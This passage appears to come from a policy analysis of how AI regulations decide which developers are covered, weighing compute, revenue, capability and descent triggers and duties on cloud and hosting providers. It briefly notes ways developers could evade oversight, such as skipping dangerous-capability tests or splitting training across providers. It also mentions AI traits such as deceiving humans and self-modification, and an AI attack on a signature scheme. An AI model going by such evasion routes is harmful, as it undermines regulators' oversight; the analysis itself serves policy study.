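A fixed threshold can also cover more models than a regulator can usefully watch. Epoch AI forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so the number would nearly double each year. The forecast may be too high if companies keep their training runs smaller, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Because one company may release a dozen models, the number of companies with the heaviest duties in the three states should grow more slowly than the number of models.

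The EU is likely to have this problem sooner because its threshold is lower and it has no revenue test. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to a change. A review of the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

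The Commission can already exempt a model above the threshold if the provider proves that it doesn't match the most advanced models. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, after considering factors such as its benchmark results and number of users. But a designated model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects that standard to rise over time, so it may be unable to designate a small team's model that is a year behind the frontier but still dangerous.

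Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would make the Commission's work more manageable. It would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from Composer 2 and other models of its size, so the Commission would have to identify any dangerous ones individually.

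## Other ways to decide who is covered

The compute and revenue tests in current laws leave out some small teams with capable models and can burden companies whose models are harmless. Other triggers would cover a different set of developers. Governments could also place duties on the companies that supply small teams with chips, model access and weights.

### Compute as a first filter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from late 2024, proposes regulating in two stages. Developers would test every model above a compute threshold for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a bioweapon. The government would then restrict only the models the tests showed to be dangerous. If a whole generation of models proved safe, the regulator could raise the threshold for the next one.

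This would spare large but harmless models from restrictions and nearly all start-ups from testing. The article argues that testing every new model would ruin many start-ups and waste effort on thousands of models that obviously pose no danger. Senator Hawley's bill to require testing by the Department of Energy also uses training to define which systems need tests. Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter.

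The weakness is that a small team's model never reaches the second stage. With a filter at 10^26 FLOP, nobody would have to test Composer 2, which took about 1.2 × 10^25, or DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues support using compute as a filter only for large, general-purpose models, because biological design tools can be dangerous with much less compute.

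A regulator could lower the filter as algorithms improve. One way is to state it in effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms much as governments adjust for inflation, but Pistillo and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed way to calculate this. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, a filter of 10^26 FLOP should drop to about 4 × 10^24 after three years. If it falls tenfold a year, the filter should drop to 10^23, which would cover far more developers. Some proposals go lower still. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one plan for an international agreement that would regulate training runs from 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $22,500 at the prices used earlier.

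*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to adjust the threshold. If models trained with 10^25 FLOP began to show a danger previously seen only in larger models, the regulator would lower the threshold to cover them. The regulator would not need to guess the rate of algorithmic progress, but this works only if someone tests a sample of models below the threshold.

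Even a well-placed filter ignores inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no existing regime that attaches duties to it.

### A revenue test

The venture capital firm a16z would prefer to separate start-ups from large companies by revenue. It invests in AI start-ups, so it would benefit from a rule that exempts them. In *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, a16z partner Guido Appenzeller describes a typical start-up as seven people around a table, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a legal background. Writing an impact report would slow such a team down badly, while a company with half a billion dollars in revenue usually has lawyers already.

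Revenue is also easier to measure than compute. A start-up that builds on an open-weight model may not know how much compute went into the model, but it knows its own revenue. And a revenue threshold goes out of date more slowly, because prices rise more slowly than chips improve. Appenzeller says chips became about a thousand times faster in ten years.

California, New York and Illinois already use revenue, but only for developers that have passed the compute threshold. A test based on revenue alone would add companies that earn a lot from models trained with less compute, including fine-tuned models. a16z mentions a company that reached an annual revenue rate of $500 million after 15 months of sales, with only tens of employees. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, worries about treating such a company like Google, but he accepts that it could afford a general counsel.

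The test would not cover well-funded labs that sell nothing. a16z itself says that a couple of PhD students can sometimes raise more than $100 million, and that some start-ups have spent that much on training within their first year. At the prices given earlier, $100 million buys about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times the compute used for R1. A team could spend it all on one model, publish the weights for free and earn no revenue. The $1 billion spending trigger would not cover this team either.

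Revenue is a16z's second choice, after regulating harmful uses of AI with the same rules for companies of every size. Laws on use apply to small teams, but they mostly take effect after someone has done harm. Appenzeller also plays down the danger, arguing that models can't really innovate and mostly repeat what is on the internet. Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme is strong evidence against that.

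### A definition based on capability

Two models with the same abilities can face different rules because one took more compute to train. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to address this by having CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, define frontier models. CAISI would consult companies, base the definition on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly.

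A developer with a large but harmless model would then escape duties meant for dangerous models, while a small team with a dangerous fine-tuned or distilled model would be covered whatever its budget. But Maldonado also wants to keep the category small and close to the current frontier, and a model can fall behind the frontier without becoming any safer. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests handling this with separate thresholds for general capability and for particular risks. A specialised biological model could then be covered for its biological risk alone.

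The main objection, as Ball and Ramakrishnan noted, is that a developer could avoid duties by never testing for dangerous skills. Requiring tests would solve this, but the law would then need another way to decide who must test.

A public body could do some of the testing itself. Anyone can test an open-weight model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and the government can pay for a test once and use it on many models. One run of AISI's simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. Trials with people in a laboratory cost far more, but automated tests needn't ruin a start-up if the government builds and runs them. Transformer's objection is strongest when each developer has to pay for its own tests.

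Public testing works less well for a closed model, because the developer has to give access. Tests also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favors compute as the main trigger.

### Following a model into its descendants

Another approach is to extend the duties attached to a covered model to models made from it, as New York's abandoned clause on distilled models would have done. Besides fine-tuning and distillation, Maldonado mentions pruning, which removes parts of a network, and quantization, which stores its weights less precisely. All of these methods can preserve much of the original model's ability at a fraction of its cost.

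Such a rule would cover many of the teams that compute thresholds miss. A company that fine-tuned a covered open-weight model would have duties, as would a team that trained its own model on a covered model's answers, even if the training cost only $2,000.

A rule based on descent alone would also cover many harmless models. It would treat R1 and its smallest student alike, even though the student lacks most of R1's skill at hard mathematics. The Allen Institute, a non-profit that publishes its models for other researchers, trained Olmo 3 partly on stronger models' outputs, so it could have the same duties as the companies that made those models.

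A model's descent can also be impossible to trace. Appenzeller points out that a start-up may download training data without knowing how others produced it. Cursor may not have known about Composer 2's alleged link to GPT-4o through Kimi.

These problems are smaller if descent only determines which models a public body should test. The law could also require developers to name any model they started from. That would cost a start-up almost nothing, and Cursor's failure to mention Kimi shows that companies don't always do it voluntarily.

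### The "precursor" traits in the Sanders and Casar bill

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 would ban some AI systems regardless of the developer's size. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI for what tomorrow’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six "superintelligence precursor" characteristics, and no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed any of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

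Casar defends binding rules by saying that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. The list also helps cover small teams because it names the dangers directly. A five-person team whose model could help design a pathogen would be covered even if it had no revenue and had split the training among several companies.

But the list hardly separates dangerous systems from ordinary ones. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said today's models can already hack into computers and automate AI research. By that description, the bill would ban the leading companies' current products. It would probably also ban GLM-5.3, and since the ban includes possession, a student with a downloaded copy could be breaking the law. A safety researcher who trained a small model to deceive people in order to study how deception arises could also be breaking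 it.

The penalties make this breadth more serious. Sanders and Casar propose prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and according to Reason the criminal provisions cover reckless as well as intentional violations. If the same traits triggered only a testing or reporting requirement, wrongly covering a harmless model would do much less damage.

Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks targeting a fully closed loop of this kind is more important and more tractable than using compute thresholds. Such a bill would exempt almost every start-up. It would also not cover a small team's biological or hacking model, unless the team used the model to improve AI.

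### Duties on cloud companies, model owners and hosting sites

Small teams often rent their chips, buy answers from a stronger model or download weights from a public site. A law could require these suppliers to check their customers, so the teams would have less to do.

Cloud companies are the best placed to notice large training runs. They already bill by the chip-hour, so they know how many chips a customer rents, of what type and for how long, as Pistillo and colleagues note. A few companies provide much of the world's cloud computing, which also makes reporting easier to organise. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to verify customers' identities and to be able to shut down the training of an advanced model, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

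At 25 percent utilisation, Cursor's share of the training for Composer 2 would have taken about 10 million H100-hours, or about 4,600 chips for three months, which a provider would certainly notice. Distilling R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters takes fewer than 900 chip-hours, or eight chips for less than five days, so the bill looks like any small customer's.

The records don't show what the customer is doing, either. Using 4,600 chips to answer customers' questions can produce much the same bill as using them to train a model. A developer could also divide its work among ten providers, so that each would see only a tenth. Regulators could combine the reports, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that data centres might move to countries with looser rules. And a team that owns its chips has no provider to report it. Tracking chips, as Barnett's training ban would require, could detect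 some of these teams but would need much more monitoring.

A law could also require developers that sell access to their models to report suspected bulk copying to a regulator. These developers can see a customer's prompts, payment details and pattern of use, as Anthropic did in February. But they can't see the training that follows, and they may mistake honest bulk customers for distillers or miss distillers who use resellers. If the copied model is open-weight and runs on the customer's own hardware, its developer can't see any of this activity.

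These reports would need independent checking, because it would be a mistake to let OpenAI or Anthropic decide which start-ups deserve an investigation.

Companies that host model weights, such as Hugging Face, can see the files, the account that uploaded them and how often people download them. A fine-tuned model usually has the same design as its base model and similar weights, so the host can often identify the base even when the uploader doesn't name it. A distilled model is harder to trace because it need not share any weights with the model it was trained to imitate. The host also can't tell from the files how much compute the training used or what people will do with their copies.

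The timing of the check matters most. If a site had to hold back a very capable model until a public body had tested it, the regulator could act before anyone copied the weights. A check after publication could do little more than identify the uploader. Even a check before publication would work only at sites that took part, because a developer can put the files on its own server. A long wait would also delay researchers who share models to let others examine their work.

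### Finding a small developer

These triggers all depend on a regulator knowing that the model exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check those figures, discover undisclosed training runs or tell whether a developer has avoided a threshold through distillation or fine-tuning.

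Transformer argues that secret training is very unlikely, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is a good argument about frontier training runs, but it doesn't apply to a team that spends $2,000 on distillation. Such a team may not be hiding at all, because it may never have heard of the rule.

If access to the newest chips depended on accepting oversight, larger teams might come forward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that this condition would discourage secret frontier training runs. A team that needs eight chips for a week has much less to lose by avoiding oversight, because it can use older chips.

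Regulators can catch smaller projects only by also covering more people who pose no danger. Suppose cloud companies had to report any customer that used a million chip-hours in a year, which costs about $2 million. The rule would narrowly catch a training run like Olmo 3's, along with many businesses that train nothing. It would miss RoseTTAFold, an academic protein model that took about 43,000 chip-hours. Lowering the threshold to 40,000 would catch RoseTTAFold, but cloud companies would also have to report any customer that kept five chips running all year.

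The burden this places on developers depends on what they must do once they are identified. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that duties should be proportionate to the risk and to what an organisation can afford. A form asking for the developer's name, the base model and a rough estimate of compute might take a start-up an afternoon. Hiring a full-time compliance officer would increase the staff of Appenzeller's seven-person company by a seventh but make no noticeable difference to the size of Google's.

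His evidence for the burden comes from board meetings, and he has an interest in stressing it, but the effects he describes are plausible. He says some founders have put off expanding to Europe because of its rules, and that some open-weight licences now exclude the EU. Start-ups there lose tools that competitors elsewhere can use. University groups have even less money for compliance, and they often do their research in order to publish models for others to examine.

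A short registration form and free public testing would therefore be easier to justify for small developers than audits or licences, which a regulator could reserve for models that did badly in the tests. This approach would cover companies like Cursor and probably most teams that publish or sell a capable model. A team that owned eight chips, started from downloaded weights and kept the result to itself could still go unnoticed.
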